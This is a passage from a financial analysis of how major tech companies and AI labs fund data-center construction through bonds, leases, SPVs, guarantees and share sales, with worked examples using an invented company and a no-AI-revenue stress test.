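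Concentration limits are harder for a borrower to overcome by paying higher interest. Vanguard's figures imply that other companies sell about $1.8 trillion of investment-grade bonds a year in the United States. If the hyperscalers sold $500 billion in that market, they would supply about a fifth of all new bonds, up from 11% in early 2026. Selling 28% of their bonds in other currencies, as the five companies did in 2026, would reduce the share to about 16%. Investors could probably absorb one such year, because the existing stock of bonds is many times larger than a year's new supply. Several such years in a row would cause more funds to reach their limits.

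Those limits might also tighten when the companies most needed to borrow. Brill told Chief Investment Officer that AI construction also supports the finances of banks, utilities and industrial companies. A fund that owned their bonds alongside Amazon's would be less diversified than it appeared, and if AI revenue disappointed, its managers might want to reduce all of these holdings at once.

How long investors expect the borrowing to last therefore matters as much as its size. Analysts expect the five companies' capex to rise from $777 billion in 2026 to $1.08 trillion in 2027, then stay between $1.15 trillion and $1.19 trillion until 2030, according to forecasts collected by Bloomberg and reported by Chief Investment Officer. A lender who believes these forecasts can expect the growth in borrowing to end within two years. But without AI revenue, the same capex would require heavy borrowing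 every year.

Amazon would probably meet resistance from bond investors before the others. It sold 39% of the five companies' bonds in 2026, so its lenders have used up more of their limits. It also has the least room to add debt in the stress test. Microsoft is better placed because investors had waited nine years for new dollar bonds from it, and Johnson & Johnson is the only other American company with the top rating from both agencies.

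## How much can leases and outside vehicles add?

Landlords and outside lenders can pay for a data center years before the company that will use it pays any rent. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026), a guide from the investment site Second Order, reports that by November 2026 the four hyperscalers and Oracle had signed about $1.3 trillion of leases that had not yet started. These deals bring in new lenders and delay payment, but they do much less to raise the total that the companies can afford to owe. In the stress test with debt limited to two times EBITDA, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together would have no room left to borrow if lenders counted these leases as debt.

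### How an outside company builds a data center

Take the $25 billion data center that Alder, the invented company, leases for fifteen years at $3 billion a year. The deal would go like this:

1. A developer finds a site with a power connection and sets up an SPV to own it.
2. Alder signs the lease before construction starts.
3. Lenders who trust Alder to pay the rent lend the SPV the $25 billion, usually in stages as the work goes on.
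4. The SPV finishes the building and hands it over. Alder installs its own servers and starts paying rent.
5. The SPV uses the rent to pay interest and repay the loan. If Alder stops paying, the lenders can take the building.

At 6% interest, the SPV would owe its lenders about $2.6 billion a year for fifteen years, leaving its owners $0.4 billion for costs and profit. If Alder had borrowed the $25 billion itself at 5%, it would have paid $2.4 billion a year and owned the building at the end. Leasing costs it about $0.6 billion a year more. In return, Alder spends nothing during construction and gets a site with power that someone else has already secured. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's guide *Financing the Data Center Boom* adds that leasing lets hyperscalers keep building without raising the leverage ratios on which their credit ratings depend.

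### Where each promise appears in the accounts

| Alder's promise | Where it appears | When Alder pays |
|---|---|---|
| Finance lease | Balance sheet, as an asset and a liability much like a loan | During the lease, mostly as repayments that operating cash flow leaves out |
| Operating lease | Balance sheet, as an asset and a liability | During the lease, out of operating cash flow |
| Lease not yet begun | Footnote only | After the landlord hands over the building |
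| Purchase commitment | Footnote only | On delivery: as capex for servers, as a running cost for electricity |
| Guarantee of another company's payments | Footnote, sometimes with a liability for its estimated value | Only if the other company fails to pay |

For accounting purposes, a lease begins when the landlord makes the building available. If Alder signed a lease in 2026 for a data center that opened in 2029, the lease would appear only in a footnote until then. At the end of March 2026, Meta had $8.8 billion of finance leases included in its property and equipment, and $182.9 billion of leases that had not begun.

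The footnote gives the plain sum of all future rent, which for Alder is 15 × $3 billion, or $45 billion. Once the lease begins, the balance sheet shows only what those payments are worth today:

value = yearly rent × (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) ÷ r

At an interest rate r of 5% and a term n of 15 years, Alder's liability would be about $31 billion. Footnote totals are therefore much larger than the debt they will eventually become.

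A purchase commitment is less like debt, because the supplier still has to deliver something. When the servers arrive, Alder pays for them and records the payment as capex, so adding its commitments to a forecast of its capex would count the same servers twice.

### Meta's Hyperion campus

Meta's largest deal of this kind pays for Hyperion, a data center campus in Louisiana. In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced a joint venture in which funds run by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, own 80% and Meta owns 20%. The buildings and their power, cooling and network connections will cost about $27 billion.

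An SPV called Beignet Investor borrowed $27.3 billion for the project. S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* rates the debt one grade below Meta's own. World Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon to fund AI?*, citing the Financial Times, reports funding of $27 billion in private credit and $3 billion of equity from Blue Owl. Private credit is loans that investment funds negotiate directly with a borrower, without a bank or a public bond sale. Blue Owl's 80% share of the construction cost is only $21.6 billion, so some of the $30 billion probably covers interest until the rent begins.

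Meta needed little new cash. It gave the venture land and partly built facilities, and received about $3 billion back. Its March accounts imply that it still had to contribute about $3.3 billion.

Meta's leases start in 2029 and last four years, with options to renew for up to twenty years in total. Rent for the first four years comes to $12.3 billion, or about $3.1 billion a year. If all the rent from those years went to the lenders and they charged 6% interest, Beignet would still owe them about $21 billion at the end. Meta could then decline to renew, and the lenders would have to find another tenant for a campus built around Meta's needs.

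They agreed to this because Meta gave a residual value guarantee, which is a promise about what the campus will be worth. If Meta leaves during the first sixteen years and certain other conditions hold, it pays

payment = guaranteed value − market value

whenever the market value is lower. The guaranteed value starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. Suppose that it had fallen to $25 billion when Meta left, and that the campus would sell for $15 billion. Meta would pay $10 billion.

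Meta also bears the risk that its chips become obsolete, because the venture pays for buildings and long-lived equipment while Meta has to buy the servers. World Finance reports a Bank of America estimate that a data center costs $50 billion per gigawatt. On that estimate, the two-gigawatt campus would cost about $103 billion fully equipped, and the venture would cover only about a quarter of it.

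Aging chips also affect the decision to renew. Moody's *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026) says they typically last four to six years, so a company that renews a lease usually has to pay for new servers too. According to IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026), fear of obsolescence has helped shorten first leases from 10–15 years to as little as four. If newer chips needed a different kind of building, Meta might leave and have to pay under the guarantee. The lenders would lose money if the campus lost its value after the sixteen years, if the guarantee's conditions were not met, or if Meta could not pay.

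Meta put its maximum loss at $46.0 billion, well above the cost of the campus. That figure includes its investment, its remaining contributions, four years of rent and the whole guarantee, so Meta would lose that much only if the campus became worthless. Meta records none of the guarantee on its balance sheet because it judges that a payment is not probable. Its auditor, EY, accepted Meta's decision to leave the SPV off the balance sheet but called the question "especially challenging".

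Moody's may add some of the guarantee to Meta's debt, while S&P counts it as zero because an appraiser valued the campus well above the guaranteed amount. That appraisal would offer little reassurance in the stress test. If AI revenue fell short across the industry, other companies would want less space at the same time as Meta, and the campus would sell for less.

Such deals have continued despite the disagreement. In July 2026 Meta (2026) announced a similar venture with the investment manager BlackRock for a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas. The campus will cost about $14 billion, and the venture is borrowing $12.5 billion, with a guarantee that starts at about $13 billion. Together the two ventures are borrowing $39.8 billion, nearly half as much as Meta owes in its own name.

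### Anthropic's chips and data centers

Outside lenders will also finance chips if someone they trust shares the risk. When Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American computing, its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. By August 2026, Epoch AI had traced almost $50 billion of debt for the plan, none of which Anthropic had borrowed.

Most of it, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. An SPV called AI XPV Platform borrows from funds run by the investment firm Apollo, from Blackstone and from several banks. It buys the chips in racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the amount they have lent never far exceeds the value of the equipment they could seize. If Anthropic's rent repaid the whole debt over five years at about 6% interest, Anthropic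 would pay roughly $8 billion a year, nearly as much as its annualized revenue when it announced the plan.

Broadcom, which benefits when more TPUs go into use, backstopped $30 billion of the debt. The debt has three parts (tranches).

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Who gets paid first | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | Ahead of B | Yes |
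| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Ahead of B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. After a sale, Broadcom covers what the A1 and A2 lenders are still owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The next table shows how the losses would be divided if Anthropic defaulted after the SPV had borrowed the full amount and repaid nothing.

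| $ billion | Racks sell for 32 | Racks sell for 15 | Racks are worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom pays | 0 | 15 | 29 |
| A1 and A2 lenders lose | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B lenders lose | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

B lenders receive 2.75 percentage points more interest than A2 lenders, a gap that would be worth $660 million a year on A2's $24 billion. But the gap compensates B lenders both for having no backstop and for being repaid after everyone else. Pricing the backstop alone would require comparing A2 with debt that had the same repayment priority but no backstop. If lenders had wanted 7% for such debt, the backstop would explain 1.25 points of the gap and repayment priority the other 1.5. Epoch AI therefore treats 2.75 points as an upper bound on what the backstop was worth to investors.

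The bound applies only to the interest rate on this deal. Investors bought $4.5 billion of unsupported debt at 8.5%, but they might not have bought $34.5 billion of it at that rate, or at all. The backstop may have mattered more for how much Anthropic's suppliers could raise than for the interest rate they paid.

Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. At each site, a separate company borrows money, builds the data center and rents the space to Fluidstack, which supplies it to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover some of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, the developer TeraWulf has promised to finish the buildings, and Fluidstack has signed a ten-year lease. If Fluidstack defaults there, Google can either pay the missing rent and take over the lease or pay a lump sum toward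 the debt. In return, Google received the right to buy TeraWulf shares.

Lake Mariner's $3.2 billion of debt still carries a 7.75% interest rate, two percentage points more than A2-rated debt. Google's support starts only when the lease begins, so until then the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish construction on time.

The data center debt works out to about $10.6 billion per gigawatt, while the chips cost more than $30 billion per gigawatt. Deals that finance only the building, like Hyperion, therefore leave the tenant to pay for the chips, which are the larger expense.

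Epoch AI concludes that financing will not soon limit the leading laboratories. The best evidence for this is that lenders arranged much of the money in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped. This shows they were willing to lend ahead of revenue, but not that they would keep lending if the revenue failed to arrive, as it does in the stress test.

### Trillion-dollar totals that overlap

Several headline figures for these obligations count many of the same contracts. Moody's found that, at the end of 2025, the four hyperscalers and Oracle had committed to pay $969 billion in rent: $202 billion on operating leases, $105 billion on finance leases and $662 billion on leases that had not begun. Moody's later put the total at $1.2 trillion, including more than $820 billion for data centers still under construction (Ma, 2026, *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can’t last forever*).

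Nikkei's $1.65 trillion of "hidden debt" covers the same five companies. *No, Big Tech Isn't Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt* (Leung, 2026) rebuilt the total from company filings and found that it combined $821 billion of leases not yet begun with $829 billion of purchase commitments. It also found that the $1.35 trillion of balance-sheet "debt" Nikkei compared it with was all the companies' liabilities, including unpaid bills and taxes, and that their actual borrowings were about $430 billion. Leung works for a company that sells financial software, but the article shows its calculations.

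Alphabet alone had more than $1 trillion of commitments in September 2026: $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, $130.5 billion of leases that had not yet begun, and $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees. Rijo gives a total of $1.08 trillion, but the three amounts add up to $1.15 trillion. The difference is close to the $75.7 billion of data center backstops, so the smaller total probably excludes them.

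| Total | Whose | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $662 billion | Five companies | December 2025 | Leases not yet begun |
| $969 billion | Five companies | December 2025 | The $662 billion plus leases already running |
| $1.65 trillion | Five companies | Filings up to July 2026 | Leases not yet begun, plus purchase commitments |
| $1.3 trillion | Five companies | November 2026 | Leases not yet begun |
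| $1.08 trillion | Alphabet | September 2026 | Purchase commitments, leases not yet begun and probably some guarantees |

The $1.3 trillion is largely an updated count of the leases in the $662 billion, plus leases the companies have signed since. It also updates half of Nikkei's total and includes Alphabet's $130.5 billion. Adding the rows together would count some leases five times.

Two companies' commitments can also cover the same servers. If Meta promises to rent computing from a cloud company, that company may order chips to serve Meta, and both the rental and the chip order appear as commitments. Commitments for a single project can overlap too. Hyperion's $27.3 billion of debt, $28 billion guarantee and $12.3 billion of rent add up to $67.6 billion, but all three relate to one $27 billion campus.

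Purchase commitments are hard to compare across companies. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) points out that when the price or quantity can vary, Alphabet counts the maximum it could owe, whereas Meta and Amazon count the minimum. Microsoft's September filing gives no total.

The amounts that fall due soon are more useful, because they limit how quickly a company could cut its spending:

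- **Alphabet** has $213.4 billion due within twelve months, more than its whole capex plan for 2026, although this includes electricity and video rights.
- **Meta** has $121.4 billion due in 2027. Three months earlier the figure was $81.7 billion, according to 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026), a Chinese-language news report.
- **Amazon** has $63.9 billion due in 2027 for property and equipment alone.

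If AI revenue collapsed in January 2027, Meta would still owe suppliers an amount equal to most of a year's capex. Some of that is for rented cloud computing, which would reduce operating cash flow rather than count as capex.

### New capacity or old capacity under another name?

The rent the five companies owe on leases that have not yet begun grew by about $640 billion between December 2025 and November 2026. If the new leases were like Alder's, where $45 billion of rent pays for a $25 billion data center, landlords would be building about $360 billion of data centers for them. Spread over four years, that would be about $90 billion a year, or an eighth of the four hyperscalers' current capex. The estimate is rough because the ratio of rent to construction cost varies widely. Hyperion's footnote shows only $12.3 billion of rent for a $27 billion campus.

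Companies that lease still need money to pay the rent. The table therefore counts each company's leases as fifteen-year debts at 5%, like Alder's, and adds them to that company's borrowing. It leaves out Microsoft because these figures combine Microsoft's share of the $1.3 trillion with Oracle's.

| $ billion, without AI revenue | Alphabet | Amazon | Meta | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 127 | 161 | 84 | 372 |
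| Leases not yet begun (total rent) | 131 | 165 | 356 | 651 |
| Value of those leases today | 90 | 114 | 246 | 451 |
| EBITDA | 134 | 120 | 124 | 378 |
| Leverage without the leases | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| **Leverage with the leases** | **1.6** | **2.3** | **2.7** | **2.2** |
| Room under a limit of 2 × EBITDA, without the leases | 141 | 79 | 164 | 384 |
| **Room with the leases** | **51** | **−35** | **−82** | **−67** |

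Counting leases as well as borrowing changes Meta's leverage the most, from the lowest of the three to the highest. Its commitments for leases that had not yet begun almost doubled between March and September. According to BTW Media, it signed about $68 billion of these leases in July alone, with terms of 18 to 20 years.

Longer terms reduce the leases' present value because more of the rent is due far in the future. If every lease ran for twenty years, their combined present value would be $406 billion, still more than the three companies' $384 billion of room. The table's estimate is also pessimistic because some of Meta's leases do not start until 2036, when its advertising business will probably be larger. It leaves out leases that are already running.

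Even so, some of the money is new. Private credit funds and SPV owners may have money that could not have gone into ordinary hyperscaler bonds. But some of it overlaps with the money available through those bonds. The bond manager Pimco, for example, lent to Hyperion but could have bought Meta's own bonds instead. Newer ways of reaching investors are still small. World Finance reports that companies raised $13.3 billion in 2025 by selling bonds backed by data center rents, less than the four hyperscalers spend on capex in a week.

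Outside lenders add the most capacity when they, or a company other than the four hyperscalers, agree to bear the loss if a project fails. The B lenders took that risk on 13% of the debt for Anthropic's chips. Broadcom took it on most of the rest, so a default would not put the loss on Alphabet's balance sheet, even though Alphabet designed the chips. But Meta kept most of the risk at Hyperion.

Alphabet also uses its own credit to back other companies' data center leases. Its signed backstops rose from $16.9 billion at the end of 2025 to $48.0 billion in September 2026, and it has promised another $27.7 billion, according to *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026). *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) explains that this support helps Google sell its chips, because young AI companies could not otherwise rent places to put them.

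These guarantees cost nothing while the tenants pay, but in the stress test the tenants would fail just as Alphabet's own AI sales disappeared. Alphabet has promised $10.0 billion of backstops for Crux AI, the venture it partly owns and whose orders are also in its backlog, so it could lose those sales and have to pay the rent too. Alphabet could use the empty buildings or sublet them, but it would have less use for them and few potential tenants.

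Alphabet could afford the payments. If every tenant with a signed backstop defaulted and the $48.0 billion came due evenly over ten years, Alphabet would owe $4.8 billion a year, about 4% of its yearly operating cash flow without AI revenue.

Ordinary rent is a heavier burden than the backstops, and leasing also limits how companies can respond to a downturn. Moody's notes that they cannot sell a leased data center or use it as collateral. Their customers may also leave before the leases end. World Finance reports that Oracle's leases run for 15 to 19 years, while most of its customers' contracts fall due within five.

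If Meta's $355.7 billion of leases each ran for fifteen years, the rent would reach about $24 billion a year once they had all begun. That is 18% of Meta's current operating cash flow, and it would reduce the cash available for building anything else.

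## Would shareholders accept the spending?

Shareholders would probably turn against the spending well before lenders refused to fund it. So far, shareholders have mostly accepted it. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back their own shares and started selling new ones, and investors bought more of Alphabet's June offering than the company had first planned to sell. But in October Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% in a day after it reported negative free cash flow and slower growth in Search. Unhappy shareholders would have more power at Microsoft and Amazon than at Alphabet and Meta, whose founders can outvote them.

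Shareholders have reason to object first because they want a higher return than lenders do. Suppose Alder, the invented company, buys $60 billion of servers that bring in $12 billion of cash a year, after running costs, for the six years they last. If Alder had borrowed the money at 5%, it would owe $11.8 billion a year, so its lenders would get everything back. But shareholders take more risk than lenders. If they could earn 9% on similar investments elsewhere, the servers are worth to them only

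$12 billion × (1 − 1.09⁻⁶) ÷ 0.09 = $53.8 billion

The purchase makes Alder's shareholders about $6 billion poorer, even though Alder can afford it and will report a profit on it. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers with more cash than they can invest well tend to spend the excess on bad projects instead of paying it out to shareholders. Companies with large, steady profits from older businesses are the obvious candidates for this kind of overspending.

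### Dividends and buybacks

Cutting payments to shareholders is the easiest way to find cash, and two of the four companies have already made most of these cuts. Alphabet used to spend more than $60 billion a year on buybacks and now spends nothing. Meta spent $26.3 billion on buybacks in 2025 but has not bought back any shares for four quarters (Gerut, 2026, *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*). Microsoft still pays shareholders about $41 billion a year at the September quarter's rate. Amazon has never paid a dividend and last bought back shares in 2022, so it has nothing to cut.

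| $ billion a year | Microsoft | Alphabet | Amazon | Meta | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buybacks before any cut | 14 | over 60 | 0 | 26 | over 100 |
| Buybacks now | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Dividends now | 27 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 42 |
| **Cash freed so far** | **0** | **over 60** | **0** | **26** | **over 86** |
| **Cash that further cuts could free** | **41** | **10** | **0** | **5** | **56** |

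Each dividend figure is an estimate, calculated by multiplying a recent quarterly dividend by the number of shares. Alphabet (2026), for example, declared 21 cents a share in February and has about 12.3 billion shares.

The cuts to shareholder payouts so far free enough cash to cover about six weeks of the four companies' capex. Further cuts would cover another four weeks, but nearly three-quarters of that cash would come from Microsoft, which needs it least. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together could save only $15 billion a year. Cutting a regular dividend also usually alarms investors more than pausing buybacks.

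Stopping buybacks also leaves nothing to offset the shares that companies give employees as pay. Meta gave employees $21 billion in shares in the first nine months of 2026. That is an annual rate of $28 billion, slightly more than it spent on buybacks in 2025.

### Selling new shares

Selling new shares reduces the percentage of the company that each existing shareholder owns, which is called dilution. Suppose Alder has 10 billion shares worth $100 each, or $1 trillion in total, and sells another billion at the same price. An investor who owned 1% now owns 0.91%. That stake is still worth $10 billion, because the $100 billion in new cash makes the company worth $1.1 trillion. But if Alder spends the cash on data centers that turn out to be worth $60 billion, the stake would fall to about $9.6 billion.

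Alphabet made the largest such sale in June 2026. It announced $80 billion of offerings on June 1 and raised the total to $84.75 billion the next day. The total reached $90 billion when the banks used their options to buy more, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026). The dilution estimates in the table are based on share counts in Davis Polk's *Alphabet $90 Billion Equity and Equity-Linked Offerings* and the prices and conversion terms that Alphabet (2026) published.

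| Part of the offering | $ billion | New shares, million |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares sold to the public | 20.7 | 59 |
| Ordinary shares sold to Berkshire Hathaway | 10.0 | 29 |
| Preferred shares that become ordinary shares in 2029 | 19.3 | 44 to 54 |
| Gradual sales on the stock market | up to 40.0 | about 113 at June prices |
| **Total** | **up to 90.0** | **244 to 255** |

Alphabet had about 12.2 billion shares before the sale, worth $4.3 trillion at June prices, so the whole program would dilute existing owners by about 2%. The preferred shares pay 6.25% a year, or about $1.2 billion, until they convert. That rate is higher than Alphabet would pay on bonds, but Alphabet never has to repay the money.

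Part of the $90 billion is for employees' taxes rather than data centers. When employees receive shares as pay, Alphabet keeps some of them and pays the employees' income tax in cash. Alphabet says it expects to raise about $30 billion through the gradual sales to cover those taxes for 2026. Morningstar's *Alphabet raises $80 billion for AI efforts* calls selling shares for this purpose an administrative change and puts the amount that matters to investors at $50 billion. Yet Alphabet previously paid these taxes out of its own cash, so the sales leave it with about $30 billion more for everything else. The $12.4 billion of shares that Alphabet sold in the September quarter probably came from the gradual sales, since the other parts closed in June.

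Alphabet's shares slipped only marginally in after-hours trading when it announced its plan to sell stock, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Berkshire Hathaway to Invest in Google (Alphabet) $80 Billion Private Placement* (2026). Alphabet later increased the offering. PYMNTS's *Alphabet Increases Record-Breaking Stock Offering to Feed AI Demand* reported that Reuters attributed the increase to investors' interest in companies expanding their AI infrastructure.

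Meta followed in October with a plan to sell up to $95 billion of stock (Almazora, 2026, *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow*). The first $35 billion includes $22.5 billion of ordinary shares sold through forward agreements. Under these agreements, banks sell borrowed shares now, and Meta usually receives the cash later, when it delivers new shares. Up to $60 billion of non-voting shares would follow in 2027. Three of Meta's chip suppliers, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, are reportedly interested in buying up to $5 billion of the ordinary shares. Meta would use some of that money to pay them for chips.

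Meta's share sale would dilute its existing shareholders about three times as much as Alphabet's sale would dilute its own. At a market value of roughly $1.5 trillion, new shareholders would own about 6% of Meta.

Selling shares has no fixed limit like a leverage ratio, but as the share price falls, a company must sell more shares to raise the same amount. If Alphabet had no AI revenue, raised its capex 52% and sold shares to cover the whole gap, it would need about $193 billion a year. At the October 29 share price, that would dilute existing owners by about 5% a year. If the price halved, as it might if AI revenue had vanished, the dilution would be about 10% a year. Borrowing costs existing owners little at first, but it uses up debt capacity.

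### What the October results did to share prices

| Company | Share-price move | Disappointing news | Encouraging news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Down 12.6% the next day | Revenue and earnings below forecasts, slower growth in Search, a second quarter of negative free cash flow | Google Cloud revenue up 103% |
| Amazon | Down more than 6% after hours | Sales and earnings below forecasts, a cautious holiday outlook | Fastest AWS growth in nearly five years |
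| Meta | Up more than 5% after hours, later down 7% | Negative free cash flow, a $10 billion legal charge | Revenue up 26%, above forecasts |

Alphabet's fall was by far the largest. Its Class A shares closed at $283.82, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). With about 12.3 billion shares, the company lost roughly $505 billion of market value, more than 50 times the quarter's cash deficit of $9.1 billion. The loss was too large to reflect only the cash Alphabet had spent, so investors must also have lowered the profits they expected over many years.

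Besides capex, Alphabet's results contained a lot of bad news that could explain the fall in its shares. David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, praised the progress in cloud computing but said "the problem is everything else." Alphabet earned $2.12 a share, while analysts had expected about $3.01, according to Huamani (2026), in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*. A loss on investments explains 55 cents of the 89-cent gap. Growth in Search revenue slowed to 12%, and YouTube's advertising revenue grew 9%. Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, said that AI Mode, the company's chatbot-style search, was earning less from advertising and had held back Search.

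Much of the spending news, by contrast, was old. Alphabet had already reported negative free cash flow of $5.9 billion for the June quarter. It had also warned in its June announcement that capex would rise significantly in 2027, and its shares hardly moved. Its latest results at the time showed Search growing 19%. Comparing two days can't separate the causes, but it suggests that shareholders tolerate heavy spending more easily while growth is speeding up in the business that pays for it. In the stress test, Alphabet's shareholders might therefore lose patience over weak advertising even if AI revenue were healthy.

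Amazon's fall is even harder to blame on capex. ABC News' *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates* (2026) reported sales of $201.9 billion against forecasts of $202.2 billion, and said investors had focused on the core business. Amazon also kept its 2026 capex plan at about $220 billion, which it had raised from $200 billion in July. However, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese-language report on the earnings call, said Amazon spent $75.9 billion in the quarter. That was well above its twelve-month average of $52.7 billion.

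Gerut reported that investors first rewarded Meta for its growth and new AI tools, then sold its shares. A few days later, after Meta announced its own share sale, analysts at the investment bank William Blair wrote that they expected investors "to continue to question the financing and potential for future capital raises".

A lower share price can affect construction only indirectly, because it doesn't take cash out of a company. The company raises less money from each new share it sells, and the shares it pays employees are worth less. If Meta's share price halved, Meta would have to give employees twice as many shares to pay them the same amount, or replace the shares with cash that it wants for data centers.

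### Who can overrule management

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, owns about 13.4% of the company but has 60.6% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each and publicly traded shares carry one. He can elect every director by himself, so other shareholders cannot vote him out or force him to cut capex. His share of the vote was 53.7% in 2013, and Meta's buybacks have since increased it by reducing the number of one-vote shares.

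Selling ordinary shares has the reverse effect, but slowly. Gerut reported that a Meta filing shows the company could have raised about $700 billion before Zuckerberg lost his majority. If all of his shares carry ten votes, he has about 3.4 billion of 5.6 billion votes, and Meta would have to issue 1.2 billion one-vote shares to reduce his share of the vote to half. Raising $700 billion from those shares implies a price of about $580 each, or $1.5 trillion for the whole company. The $35 billion first part of the current sale would reduce his share of the vote by only about 0.6 percentage points.

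Zuckerberg told a special committee of Meta's directors that he would not support a significant share sale that reduced his voting power, according to Rijo (2026), in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*. Management had told the board in May that Meta might need hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, starting as early as the fall. The talks became so tense that the committee discussed resigning, but after eight months and 33 committee meetings, he and the committee agreed to create nonvoting shares. Every shareholder will receive one for each share held after January 19, 2027, and Meta can then sell more of them without weakening Zuckerberg's control.

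The directors could not impose a share sale that he opposed, but he could not make investors buy shares. The committee wanted to raise money "before competitors saturate various funding options", and it named Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI as rivals for the same investors. While Meta paid for everything out of advertising, outside shareholders had little influence beyond selling their shares, but they can refuse to provide the new money it now needs.

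Alphabet has a similar structure. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a little over half the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. The company already has a non-voting class, which made up half of the ordinary shares it sold to the public in June.

At Microsoft and Amazon, each share has one vote, and no shareholder holds close to a majority. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, owns less than a tenth of the company. Shareholders could therefore replace the directors, but they would have to organize. Many of the shares belong to index funds, which can't sell over a spending plan they dislike and rarely lead campaigns against directors. Still, an investor with a small stake can win concessions if larger shareholders might support it. In 2013, after years of weak share performance, Microsoft offered a board seat to ValueAct, an investment firm that owned less than 1% of its shares.

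Microsoft's managers are probably the most exposed to a shareholder revolt in principle but the least likely to face one soon, because the company can still pay for construction and dividends from its cash flow. Amazon has both dispersed ownership and the largest cash deficit.

### Reality Labs, an earlier test of shareholders' patience

Meta has already spent years using advertising profits to fund a business that loses money. Reality Labs, its division for virtual reality headsets and smart glasses, lost about $84 billion from 2020 to 2025, according to Meta's annual results. *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, gives expected losses for 2026 and 2027.

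| Year | Operating loss at Reality Labs, $ billion |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 6.6 |
| 2021 | 10.2 |
| 2022 | 13.7 |
| 2023 | 16.1 |
| 2024 | 17.7 |
| 2025 | 19.2 |
| 2026 (expected) | 18 to 19 |
| 2027 (expected) | about 15 |

Shareholders did object to heavy spending in 2022. Meta's shares fell about 25% on October 27, after it forecast another large rise in costs for 2023, and ended the year down 64%. Spending on Reality Labs was only one cause. Meta's revenue was shrinking for the first time since the company went public, Apple's privacy changes had made its advertisements less effective, and technology shares overall fell by about a third that year.

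Zuckerberg reduced Meta's total spending under pressure from shareholders, even though no one could outvote him. Meta cut 11,000 jobs in November 2022 and announced another 10,000 cuts the following March. It also lowered its capex plans and spent about $28 billion in 2023, down from $32 billion the year before. The share price nearly tripled in 2023. But Meta kept funding Reality Labs, which many shareholders disliked, and the division's loss grew that year and in each of the next two.

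The case supports the view that a founder can keep a loss-making project going for years, but AI is a much harder test. In the September 2026 quarter, Reality Labs lost $4.1 billion, about an eighth of Meta's operating cash flow. Capex was more than eight times that loss and exceeded Meta's entire operating cash flow. Meta could pay for headsets and still buy back shares, and in 2022 it could calm investors by cutting elsewhere. If shareholders objected now, Meta would have little else to cut. Even its planned cuts at Reality Labs, intended partly to help pay for AI, would save only $3 billion to $4 billion in 2027, or about nine days of capex.

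### The risk of building too little

Executives argue that spending too little on AI would be a worse mistake than spending too much. Alphabet's Sundar Pichai told analysts in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than that of overinvesting. Zuckerberg said in 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that being late to superintelligence would be worse. Amazon's Andy Jassy calls AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity that the company can afford to fund, and expects annual AWS revenue to exceed $1 trillion within five to ten years. He says customers take new capacity almost as soon as Amazon installs it.

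The argument is stronger than it may sound, because it can justify building even when success is unlikely. Suppose Alder would lose $60 billion if it built data centers and AI disappointed, and $240 billion of future profit if it didn't build and AI succeeded. Building has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of success is above

60 ÷ (60 + 240) = 20%

The conclusion depends on the $240 billion figure, which Alder's managers have to guess. They may guess high, because if a rival won, the company would lose its leading position and they might lose their jobs.

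Many shareholders would also calculate this differently because they own the rivals too. If Alder didn't build and competitors earned $200 billion of the $240 billion it gave up, an index fund that owned all of them would lose only $40 billion. For that fund, building makes sense only if the chance of success is above 60 ÷ (60 + 40), or 60%. At a 50% chance, Alder's managers would want to keep building, but the fund would want them to stop.

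Strong AI sales currently keep both sides fairly content. In the stress test, each quarter without those sales would lower the estimated chance of success. That estimate would fall below the fund's threshold long before it fell below the managers'. Microsoft and Amazon would then have to persuade shareholders who could replace their directors. Zuckerberg, Page and Brin could keep spending until they needed more money than their advertising businesses and lenders would provide.

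## How long could spending continue without matching AI revenue?

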